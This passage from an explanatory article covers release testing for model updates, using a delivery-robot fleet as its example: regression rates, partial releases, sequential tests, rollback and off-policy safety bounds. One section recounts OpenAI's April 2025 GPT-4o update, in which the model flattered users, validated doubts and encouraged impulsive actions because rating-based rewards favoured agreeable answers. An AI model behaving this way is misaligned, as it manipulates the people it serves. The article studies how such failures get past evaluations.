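| Incumbent wrong | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

The gain of one percentage point is the difference between the 3% of scenes that only the new model gets right and the 2% that only the old model gets right. In a test of 10,000 scenes, that is 300 repairs and 200 regressions. The same overall scores for the two models could also result from no regressions, or from as many as 400, so the company has to compare the models scene by scene.

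*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the newly wrong cases "negative flips" and defines the negative flip rate over N test cases as

NFR = (1/N) × (number of cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong).

The negative flip rate here is 2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new model's error rate to get the "negative flip impact". Here that is 0.02 / 0.04 = 50%, so half of the candidate's errors are on inputs that the incumbent gets right.

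Regressions are common in language models, where researchers have measured them across real releases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of open models, and average accuracy rose in every pair. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. (Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, which would turn the 2% above into 2.1%, so an acceptance test should state its denominator.)

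Predicting which cases will break would save engineers work. On multiple-choice questions, regressions were concentrated where the old model had low confidence, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest-looking 10% of requests back to the old model. Because this also discarded correct answers from the new model, it clearly helped in only one of the three cases they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. The delivery company therefore can't restrict its regression tests to scenes that were difficult for the old model.

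The software around a model also affects how often an update causes regressions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged how relevant documents were to a query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the regression rate was 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. By the same logic, engineers should test a robot's detector with the settings and thresholds it will have on the street.

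Some regressions come from chance in training rather than from the new data, as Li and colleagues saw when they changed only the random seed. A second training run shows roughly how many regressions arise this way. The robots will still make these mistakes if the company releases a candidate that has them, but the company may be able to avoid them by choosing a different run instead of changing the data.

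A reasonable acceptance test for the snow update would require fewer collisions on snow, limit the regression rate in each kind of weather, and allow no failures on a fixed list of critical scenes, such as a child stepping off a kerb. The company can use confidence bounds to judge how sure it can be of the measured gain. The fixed list loses value if engineers keep adjusting candidates until one passes, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing on newly discovered hazards as well.

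### Matching the tests to the model

In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues separate tests of four things: a model's predictions, the plans a system chooses with them, the system's behaviour once it acts, and its operation over time, including updates and rollbacks. Many of these tests also suit the models that come before and after a world model in the system.

| Model | What to compare between incumbent and candidate | What an average score can hide |
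|---|---|---|
| Perception model | Missed and misplaced objects by weather and distance; whether it keeps track of a pedestrian behind a van; whether its confidence matches its error rate | Overconfidence in rare, dangerous scenes |
| World model | Errors by how far ahead it predicts; whether a different action changes the forecast; how it ranks possible plans | A realistic forecast that makes a dangerous plan look best |
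| Policy | Collisions, near misses, interventions, recoveries and completed trips, in simulation and on a closed course | A robot that avoids collisions by refusing to move |

Wang and colleagues recommend testing a world model by scoring the same set of plans with the model and with an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. For example, a robot behind a slow pram can wait, pass on the left or pass on the right. The simulator scores these plans 5, 8 and −40, the last because a cyclist is coming. The candidate world model scores them 5, 8 and 9. Its first two scores match the simulator's, but the robot passes on the right because the model scores that plan highest. The "selection regret" is the simulator's score for the best plan minus its score for the chosen one, or 8 − (−40) = 48. The simulator has to be independent because one built from the same learned model might miss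 the cyclist too.

A policy needs closed-loop tests, in which its actions affect what it encounters next. Replaying old logs isn't enough, because Li and colleagues found that a policy's offline score can improve while its driving gets worse. The results also need to be expressed as rates, such as collisions per 10,000 trips, with a stated distance below which a pass counts as a near miss.

Wang and colleagues present these protocols as recommendations, and they found few studies that tested a system over repeated releases. The evidence that updates cause regressions is stronger than the evidence that any particular set of tests will catch them.

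### Expert review and approval

After the tests, experts examine the individual failures. At three minutes each, the 200 regressions above would take about ten hours to review. The experts look for a shared cause and rank the failures by the harm they could do, since 150 needless stops may matter less than two failures to detect a child.

Developers have no agreed rule for when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies that work on autonomous driving. The practitioners described building up evidence through simulation, hardware tests, closed courses and public roads, and sometimes returning to an earlier stage when the software changed. The researchers found important gaps in how companies decide whether they have enough evidence. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine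 through their own contacts.

Waymo has published more about how it decides what to release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for approving a release candidate. One compares predicted collision rates, by severity, with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Others cover behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with road rules, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method is enough and that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so people have to weigh the results together. They don't publish the pass marks, so an outsider can't tell how large a regression Waymo would accept.

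At the delivery company, a named person should make the final decision and record the reasons, including any objections from reviewers. That person needs the authority to reject a candidate even when its scores are good. Otherwise, reviewers may find a problem and the release may still go ahead.

### Shadow running and partial release

In shadow running, the candidate receives live sensor data and computes what it would do while the incumbent still controls the robot. If the two disagree on 1% of trips, the company can study 100 disagreements a day without exposing anyone to the candidate's mistakes.

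Running the candidate model alongside the incumbent works well for a detector, because engineers can check both models' outputs against the same images. It is less informative for a policy, because the logs show only what happened after the incumbent's choices. Running two models on one computer can also slow them down, so engineers need to check the candidate's timing separately.

The company can then let the candidate control a small part of the fleet. A 5% release covers 500 trips a day. At the usual rate of 2 minor collisions per 10,000 trips, those robots would have one collision every ten days on average. If the candidate doubled the rate, they would have one every five days.

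A difference that small takes weeks to detect. After 30 days, the company would expect 3 collisions at the old rate and 6 at the doubled rate, but the old rate would produce 6 or more about 8% of the time. If the company checks the data only once and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, it needs about 13 weeks of data and should raise the alarm at 15 or more collisions.

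Releasing the candidate to every robot would provide the same amount of data in under five days. If the candidate doubled the collision rate, the expected number of extra collisions while collecting that data would be about nine with either release. But a partial release limits the harm from more severe faults. If the candidate had 20 times the usual collision rate and the company took a day to respond, a 5% release would result in about 2 collisions and a full release in about 40.

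Warning signs that occur more often can give an earlier answer, and Picardi and colleagues suggest using emergency stops. If the robots normally make 200 emergency stops per 10,000 trips, the 5% group makes 10 a day, and a doubling would usually be visible within a day. But a robot that fails to see a pedestrian won't brake at all, so a steady number of stops doesn't prove that the candidate is safe.

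Serious injuries are too rare for this kind of monitoring. At the fleet's usual rate, the 5% group would cause one every 2,000 days on average, so the company has to bound the risk of rare harm in other ways.

The company should choose the robots for the partial release at random from every district. If it starts with the flattest streets, the candidate will look better than it is. With a random choice, the other 95% of the fleet provides a comparison in the same weather, unlike last month's collision rate.

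### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

People will check the results before the 13 weeks are over. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data, and each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If the company tested each week's data separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 13 weeks would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Testing the running total each week lowers that chance, but it stays above 5%.

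A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within its limit no matter how often someone looks. For the 5% release, one simple version uses the quantity

L = 2^k × e^(−0.1t),

where k is the number of collisions so far and t is the number of days. L measures how much better a doubled rate explains the record than the old rate does. Each collision doubles L, and each day without one reduces it by about 10%. If the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check it every hour and stop the release when it reaches 20, which takes 6 collisions by day 7 or 9 by day 30.

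If the rate has doubled, L takes about 12 weeks on average to reach 20. If it has risen tenfold, five or six days are usually enough, and the company doesn't have to wait for a planned end date. The lack of an alarm means only that the evidence of harm is not yet strong, so the company needs a separate rule for when to expand the release.

Software companies use similar methods for partial releases, which they call canary tests. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a Netflix system that monitors new software continuously and can stop a release automatically. The simple formula above assumes a known, steady collision rate, which a real fleet won't have. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) instead compares event counts in randomly assigned groups and lets the underlying rates vary over time, which would suit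 robots that collide more often at rush hour.

### Monitoring and rollback

After the full release, the company has to check whether the update fixed the original fault, as a recent Waymo case shows. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Waymo had told the regulator that on 17 November 2025 it finished installing a software fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier evaluation happened after that date.

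The query doesn't establish that the fix failed. The cars may also have met more school buses after the fix than before it, so the share of incidents doesn't show whether the risk per bus went up or down. The delivery company would likewise need the number of collisions per icy trip to judge the snow update, because the total number of winter collisions would also depend on the weather.

The company should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback and who can order one at night. Wang and colleagues would count a rollback as successful only if the company restores the whole previous combination of software, the system passes a short test chosen in advance, and it returns to service by a set deadline. A common mistake is to restore the model's parameters but leave the new alarm thresholds in place, which creates a combination that nobody has tested. Rehearsing the rollback on a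 few robots can reveal this mistake before an emergency.

Restoring the old version also restores the faults that the update fixed. If the company rolls back the snow update in January, its robots will again brake too late on ice, so it should lower their top speed at the same time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, through most of these steps, but the update still failed and the company withdrew it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually full account. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it tested many small changes independently, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

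The changes combined in the April candidate included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

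The offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Managers weighed the favourable results against the testers' unease and released the model. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

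The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the training reward, so they were unlikely to detect a model that earned approval by flattering people.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that its behaviour was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The release had taken only two days, so all users had the new model before the problem became clear.

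OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes offer a new version first to volunteers who would give direct feedback.

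The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it explained too little in the release notes about what had changed. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list each one's known limitations.

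## Estimating the performance gain before the update is applied

A partial release measures a candidate policy by giving it control of real robots. Off-policy evaluation can assess the candidate earlier because it uses trips that the incumbent policy has already made. It estimates the candidate's value, which is its average return per trip. A trip's return is the sum of the rewards the robot collects on it. In most of the examples below, a punctual trip has a return of 1 and a late one has a return of 0, so a policy's value is the share of its trips that are punctual.

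*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls these estimates a natural gate before deployment. A narrow interval above the incumbent's value supports releasing the candidate, while a wide interval means only that the logs don't contain enough information to tell whether the candidate is better.

### Reweighting a single decision

For example, the incumbent chooses between the ramp and the detour at random, with the probabilities below, and the candidate would choose the detour more often. The logs contain 1,000 trips.

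| Route | Logged trips | Punctual | Incumbent's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 800 | 720 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 200 | 170 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

Importance sampling weights each logged return by how much more often the candidate would have made the same choice. Write π₀ for the incumbent, π₁ for the candidate, and r(s, a) for the average return after action a in situation s. The candidate's value in that situation is

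V(π₁) = Σ π₁(a|s) r(s, a) = Σ π₀(a|s) × [π₁(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] × r(s, a),

where both sums run over the possible actions. The expression on the right is an average over the incumbent's own choices, which the logs contain. Engineers can therefore estimate it by multiplying each logged return by the ratio in brackets and averaging the results. Here that gives (0.5 × 720 + 3 × 170) / 1,000 = 0.87. The incumbent's value is 0.89, so the company can reject the candidate without ever running it.

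This works only if the incumbent sometimes takes each action the candidate would take, and if the logs record the probability with which the incumbent chose each action. The logs must also record whatever influenced the choice. If a remote operator sent robots round the detour whenever the ramp looked crowded, and nobody recorded the crowding, trips by the detour would not be comparable with trips by the ramp.

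### Why long sequences are harder

A trip involves many decisions. The probability of a whole sequence τ of situations and actions is

P(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The terms p and P describe how the trip starts and how the street responds. They are the same under both policies, so they cancel when engineers divide the candidate's probability by the incumbent's. The weight of the trip is then the product of the ratios at each step:

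w(τ) = [π₁(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π₁(a₂|s₂) / π₀(a₂|s₂)] × …

The company therefore doesn't need to know how pedestrians behave, but small differences between the policies multiply at each step. If the ratio is 1.5 at each of 10 steps, the weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

For example, if the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step and the candidate chooses one of them 75% of the time, each ratio is either 1.5 or 0.5. On ten-step trips, about one logged trip in 1,000 has a weight of 58, while a trip with five ratios of each kind has a weight of 0.24. A few trips can therefore dominate the average. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged trips by their average squared weight to estimate how many equally weighted trips would give a similarly precise estimate.

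| Decisions per trip | Largest weight | What 10,000 logged trips are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | About 1,070 trips |
| 20 | 3,325 | About 115 trips |
| 50 | 640 million | Less than 1 trip |

A robot that adjusts its steering ten times a second makes 50 decisions in five seconds. Importance sampling becomes less reliable as the number of decisions grows, so it is better suited to a few larger choices, such as which route to take or whether to wait at a crossing. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips, makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias, and it also becomes less reliable over many decisions.

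### Learned simulators and doubly robust estimates

Engineers can avoid the product of ratios by fitting a simulator to the logs and running the candidate in it. They must assume that the simulator is accurate in the situations the candidate would reach. Running more simulated trips reduces random error but does not correct errors in the simulator.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) showed how this goes wrong even in a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. The policy that collected the data rarely made some of the moves, so even large datasets contained a few of them only once or twice. Ordinary learning from the fitted model sometimes produced disastrous policies because it exploited the model's errors about those moves. Similarly, if two robots had tried a shortcut through a shopping arcade and both had arrived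 on time, a simulator fitted to those trips might predict success every time. A search for the best policy would then favour the arcade because of that error.

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. For a single decision, it is

V̂ = average of [ĝ(s, π₁) + w × (R − ĝ(s, a))],

where ĝ(s, π₁) is the return the model predicts for the candidate, ĝ(s, a) is its prediction for the action the incumbent took, R is the actual return and w is the weight. In the ramp example, let the model be right about the ramp but predict that 95% of detour trips are punctual, when the true figure is 85%. It predicts a value of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.93 for the candidate. The detour trips make up a fifth of the log, have a weight of 3 and fall short of the prediction by 0.10 on average, so the correction is 0.2 × 3 × (−0.10) = −0.06. The result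 is 0.87, as before.

If the model is right, its errors average zero, so mistakes in the weights don't bias the estimate, and if the model is wrong, weights based on the right probabilities correct it. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Abstention* that when engineers have to estimate both the model and the probabilities, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, so moderately good estimates of both can give a good final estimate, but bad estimates of both can't. Over long sequences the ratios still multiply together, but they now weight the model's errors instead of whole returns.

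### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate above the incumbent's value may still be luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned off-policy evaluation into a rule for accepting or rejecting an update:

1. Scale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and choose δ, the acceptable chance of accepting a policy that falls below the required value.
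2. Put one fifth of the logged trips in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Use the training set to choose one candidate.
4. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value, which will exceed the true value with probability at most δ.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the required value, usually the incumbent's. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

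Splitting the data matters because a search through many policies on one dataset will find some that look good by chance. Most of the data goes into the test set, which determines how tight the bound is.

Under the rule with δ = 0.05, a bad candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that 95% of released candidates are improvements. If a company tests 100 candidates that are all slightly worse than the incumbent, up to five will pass on average, and none of them will be an improvement.

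Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. For n independent weighted returns between 0 and b, the true average is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured average minus

b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the candidate always takes an action that the incumbent took a fifth of the time, the largest weight is 5, so b = 5. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, and the margin is 5 × √(3.00 / 20,000), or about 0.061. If the incumbent's value is 0.89, a candidate with an estimated value of 0.93 fails because its lower bound is 0.869, while one with an estimated value of 0.96 passes with a lower bound of 0.899.

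| Test trips | Margin if b = 5 | Margin if b = 58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.071 |

Halving the margin requires four times as much data, but a stricter δ widens it only a little, from 0.061 to 0.076 when δ = 0.01. Large weights increase the data requirement the most. With ten decisions per trip and weights up to 58, the company would need about 1.3 million test trips, or more than four months of the whole fleet's work, to restore the 0.061 margin.

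The current policy's performance is also estimated, so a careful test allows for error in that estimate too. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the accept-or-keep rule to a driving policy, but compares a lower bound on the candidate's performance with a point estimate of the current policy's performance on the same test data. If that estimate happens to be low, a worse candidate can pass. Computing a bound on the difference in performance between the two policies is safer. This bound can also be tighter, particularly when the candidate changes few decisions.

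### What tighter bounds gain

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the returns. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses their measured standard deviation σ, and its margin is

σ × √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If σ = 1 in the example above, the margin for 10,000 trips falls from 0.061 to about 0.031. Hoeffding's inequality would need almost 40,000 trips to reach that margin. With little data there is no such gain. At n = 100 the margin is 0.71, of which the second term accounts for 0.43, while Hoeffding's margin is 0.61. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports the same difficulty in bounding the average cost of a learned policy from 100 test runs, where the range term dominates however low the observed costs are.

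In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a lower bound designed for large weights. It replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid. Its range term then depends on c instead of the largest possible weight. They choose the cap using a small, separate part of the data.

They also tried two tighter methods that rest on usually false assumptions. Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates how much the average varies by drawing repeated samples from the data. They call the versions that use these methods "semi-safe". In 100,000 simulated trials with skewed data and an allowed error rate of 5%, the capped bound was never wrong and the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time.

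On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the capped bound produced a safe improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 when Thomas and colleagues also kept the candidate close to the original policy. The bootstrap needed as few as 50. With each bound, fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies were worse than the required value, and there were no such errors in a small grid problem or a marketing problem built on real company data. These results make the bootstrap attractive, but they come from three problems, and a company that uses it is relying on empirical evidence rather than a proof.

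### Keeping the incumbent's choice where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, baseline bootstrapping, limits changes to the policy situation by situation, whereas a test at the end can only accept or reject the whole policy. The method counts how often each action appears in the logs for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

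Say that robots have come up behind a slow pram 300 times, and the threshold is 50.

| Action | Incumbent's probability | Times logged | Share punctual | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 180 | 80% | 0% |
| Pass on the left | 30% | 90 | 88% | 90% |
| Pass on the right | 10% | 30 | 97% | 10% |

Passing on the right has the best record, and ordinary learning would choose it every time. Baseline bootstrapping leaves its probability at 10% because 30 trips are too few. The method can't lower the probability either, so it preserves the incumbent policy's bad choices as well as its good ones. A variant can lower the probability of an action with few records but can't raise it. This variant did better in most of the experiments, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

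The proof applies to problems with finitely many situations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at most ζ below the incumbent's, so the guarantee allows a loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that improvement is "not necessarily achieved" with this whole family of methods.

How much data does a small ζ take? Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give the standard threshold as

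N = [32 V² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)] × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ),

where V is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In Laroche and colleagues' grid, the incumbent's value was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. For a permitted loss of 0.1, with V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 33 million examples of each action in each square. Their experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

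Wienhöft and colleagues proved tighter bounds, under which the required count grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of situations. But they note that the theoretical threshold is often too large for practical use, so researchers set it by hand. The evidence for safety at those thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each test and averaged the worst 1% of results. In the grid, baseline bootstrapping did at least as well as the incumbent, except that it fell slightly short when both the threshold and the dataset were very small. When the incumbent was already close to the best possible, they judged only their own methods safe. When the incumbent was poor, their methods were too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better.

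A camera image never repeats exactly, so a robot can't count how often it has seen a situation. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted similar situations as partial matches. Over 300 runs, ordinary deep reinforcement learning made the helicopter perform worse on average than the incumbent. With baseline bootstrapping it performed better on average, and a threshold of 8 or more also improved the worst 10% of runs. They measured similarity as a simple distance between positions and speeds, but a similarity measure would be much harder to define for a street full of people.

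Engineers need less data if they know that several situations share a cause. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pooled the counts for such situations, as the delivery company might for all icy pavements with the same chance of a skid. Over 1,024 repetitions per problem, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 in some problems. But in three of the five problems, some runs produced a policy that performed worse than the incumbent, and the losses were larger than with ordinary baseline bootstrapping because one wrong estimate affected many situations. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss was within the permitted ζ, but in one problem, a simulated taxi, ζ was about 2,895, and staying within such a wide limit is weak evidence of safety.

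If the logs lack the current policy's action probabilities, engineers can estimate them, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for that case.

### Abstaining and taking small steps

Sawarni and colleagues propose another way to decide when to defer to the incumbent, for a single choice between two options. Their method finds the policy that looks best and others that look almost as good. Where these policies disagree, the learner can abstain and leave the incumbent's choice in place. A bonus for abstaining controls how cautious the learner is. They try several bonuses and use held-out data to compute a lower bound on each resulting policy's gain over the incumbent.

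In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the false acceptance rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 or more examples, the method improved on the incumbent more often and by a larger margin than two versions of Thomas and colleagues' method and a simpler learner with the same final test. With 500 or fewer, the simpler learner did better. Abstention therefore helps only once there is enough data to tell which policies are nearly as good as the best.

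The weights also stay small if the candidate stays close to the incumbent. Liu and Xiong (2026) used this in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* to update a controller that decides which language-model agents to call and what each may read. Each update changes the probability of any action by at most a chosen fraction η, so the ratio at each step is at most 1 + η. Over five decisions, the largest weight is about 3 when η = 0.25 and 32 when η = 1.

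One method fits candidate updates of several step sizes, collects fresh trajectories under the current controller, and computes a lower bound on each candidate's gain, corrected for the number of candidates. The controller changes only if the best bound is positive. In small artificial tasks, where every true gain could be calculated, the method accepted no harmful candidate in 6,000 validation runs. It has also been applied to teams of agents working on long documents, with 8,000 validation episodes for each certificate.

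Those experiments showed that testing changes one at a time can miss a good update. For programming problems, a tool that tests and repairs code is useful only after another agent has written some. When Liu and Xiong fitted and ranked candidates without accounting for such interactions, they never found this combination, and accuracy on one set of problems was 17 points lower. In the April 2025 GPT-4o update, by contrast, changes that looked good separately did harm together.

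In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) addressed the slow progress of Thomas and colleagues' 2015 method by training a neural network to predict the lower bound from a policy's parameters, then adjusting the policy to raise the prediction. They tested this in simulation on buses that can leave a fixed route to collect passengers. In the worst 5% of outcomes, the original policy carried 57.1 passengers an hour and theirs carried 63.5, an improvement of 11.3%. Thomas and colleagues' method improved on the original policy by 0.8%, and the best of three ordinary offline methods improved on it by 8.6%.

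This is good evidence that the bound is a useful training target, but weaker evidence for the certificate, because the network learns from bounds computed on a single set of trajectories and the procedure does not separately test the final policy on fresh data. If a policy is chosen for its high predicted bound, part of that bound may be prediction error. A company could use the method to find candidates and then test them on held-out data.

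### Actions the logs never contain

The delivery fleet's incumbent model never crosses the tram tracks away from a marked crossing. If a candidate model would do so on 10% of trips, the company cannot learn what would happen on those trips by reweighting the incumbent's logged trips. The effect on the estimate depends on how the company scores a trip.

Suppose that 90% of the candidate's other trips are punctual, but only half of those across the tracks are. Its true value is then 0.86. Plain importance sampling gives the missing trips a return of zero and estimates 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is too low. Thomas and colleagues rely on this underestimation when they scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, because it can't make a bad policy pass. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which here is 90% of the number of trips, and estimates 0.90. If the company counted collisions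 as negative returns, a missing trip would count as a trip without a collision, and even the plain estimate would be too favourable.

A simple check is whether the weights average about 1. An average of 0.9 in a large log suggests that the candidate puts a tenth of its probability on unlogged actions. The average is unstable for long sequences, so engineers should also compare the two policies' choices directly. If the candidate takes new actions, they need to test those actions on a closed course or in a simulator they have validated for them. Baseline bootstrapping avoids the problem because an action with a count of zero keeps the probability the incumbent gave it, which is also zero.

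### Distribution shift after logging

All these guarantees assume that the robots' actions will have the same effects in future as they had on the logged trips. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if this assumption fails. The October version of the braking policy could pass a sound test on summer logs and still brake badly on ice. If the logs contain some icy trips, engineers can give those trips more weight or test them separately. If they contain none, adding more summer trips narrows the confidence interval but doesn't show how the policy will perform in winter.

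One response is to require a larger gain. *InvEvolve* (2026) replays each new rule for restocking inventory on past data and deploys it only if it beats the current rule by a margin chosen to cover the worst assumed mismatch between replay and real use. Sawarni and colleagues calculate that if the distribution of outcomes can shift by up to α in their measure of distance, the worst-case value of a policy that always commits to one of the two options falls by α. In both cases, somebody has to choose the size of the mismatch to allow for, and it can't be estimated from the logs for a kind of weather they don't contain.

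### Many candidates, one test set

Testing many candidates on the same test set raises the chance that at least one will pass when it should not, just as checking a partial release repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 64%.

When the company knows in advance how many candidates it will test, a simple correction is to divide δ by that number. For 20 candidates, this raises the Hoeffding margin from 0.061 to 0.087. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives bounds for language models that draw several answers and keep the best. These bounds hold for all the candidate settings at once and account for their shared test data. The method keeps the original model if none of the bounds is positive. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact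 only as the dataset grows without limit.

Correction is harder when engineers look at a failed result, adjust the candidate and test it again on the same data. The test data has then helped to shape the candidate, and nobody can say how many policies the engineers have implicitly compared. Thomas and colleagues' repeated version reuses old test data in this way. They judged the resulting bias to be small compared with the caution of their bound, but they didn't prove it. Testing on new logs collected after the candidate is final avoids the problem. Even with fresh data each time, the risk of at least one wrong acceptance accumulates over successive updates. Thomas's *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017) corrects the limit on that risk over k rounds from 2δ to kδ.

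### A return that omits what matters

A confidence bound applies only to the return the company chose to measure. In Kang and colleagues' main comparison, the reward was the number of passengers served, so the 11.3% improvement doesn't show whether people already on the bus arrived later. In their case study of a Chicago route, they also penalised losing passengers who gave up waiting.

Liu and Xiong's certificate covers the return, which is accuracy minus a penalty for computing. They say that accuracy on new problems remains an empirical question. When they raised the penalty, the controller used less computing, but it scored 75.7% instead of 84.3% on one set of programming problems. Both controllers came from certified updates, each certified for the return with its own penalty.

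The delivery company has the same problem because its points for punctual trips favour the driving style that triples minor collisions. More logs would make the company more certain of the gain in points, but wouldn't help it decide whether better punctuality justifies the extra collisions. It should therefore estimate punctuality, collisions and near misses separately, with a limit for each.

Rare events remain hard to measure even with separate estimates. The margin of 0.061 is about 300 times the incumbent's rate of minor collisions. Serious injuries are rarer still, so the company needs other methods to bound the risk an update adds.

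## Estimating the added risk before the update is applied

Suppose a new candidate cuts the delivery fleet's minor collisions from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000 trips but raises serious injuries from 1 to 3 per million. Over a year of 3.65 million trips, it would cause about 180 fewer minor collisions and about 7 more serious injuries. A company that gave every collision the same weight would accept this candidate, because it prevents 25 minor collisions for each serious injury it adds.

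A test large enough to measure the reduction in minor collisions can easily miss the increase in serious injuries. In 100,000 test trips, the company would expect 15 minor collisions with the candidate instead of 20 with the incumbent, and 0.3 serious injuries instead of 0.1. The chance of completing the test without a serious injury is e^(−0.3), or 74%, for the candidate and 90% for the incumbent. A test with no serious injuries is therefore almost as likely with the more dangerous model, so it is very weak evidence of safety.

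### The 3/n rule

A clean test does put a limit on how high the injury rate could be. If each trip has a chance p of causing a serious injury, independently of the others, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

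p ≈ 3/n.

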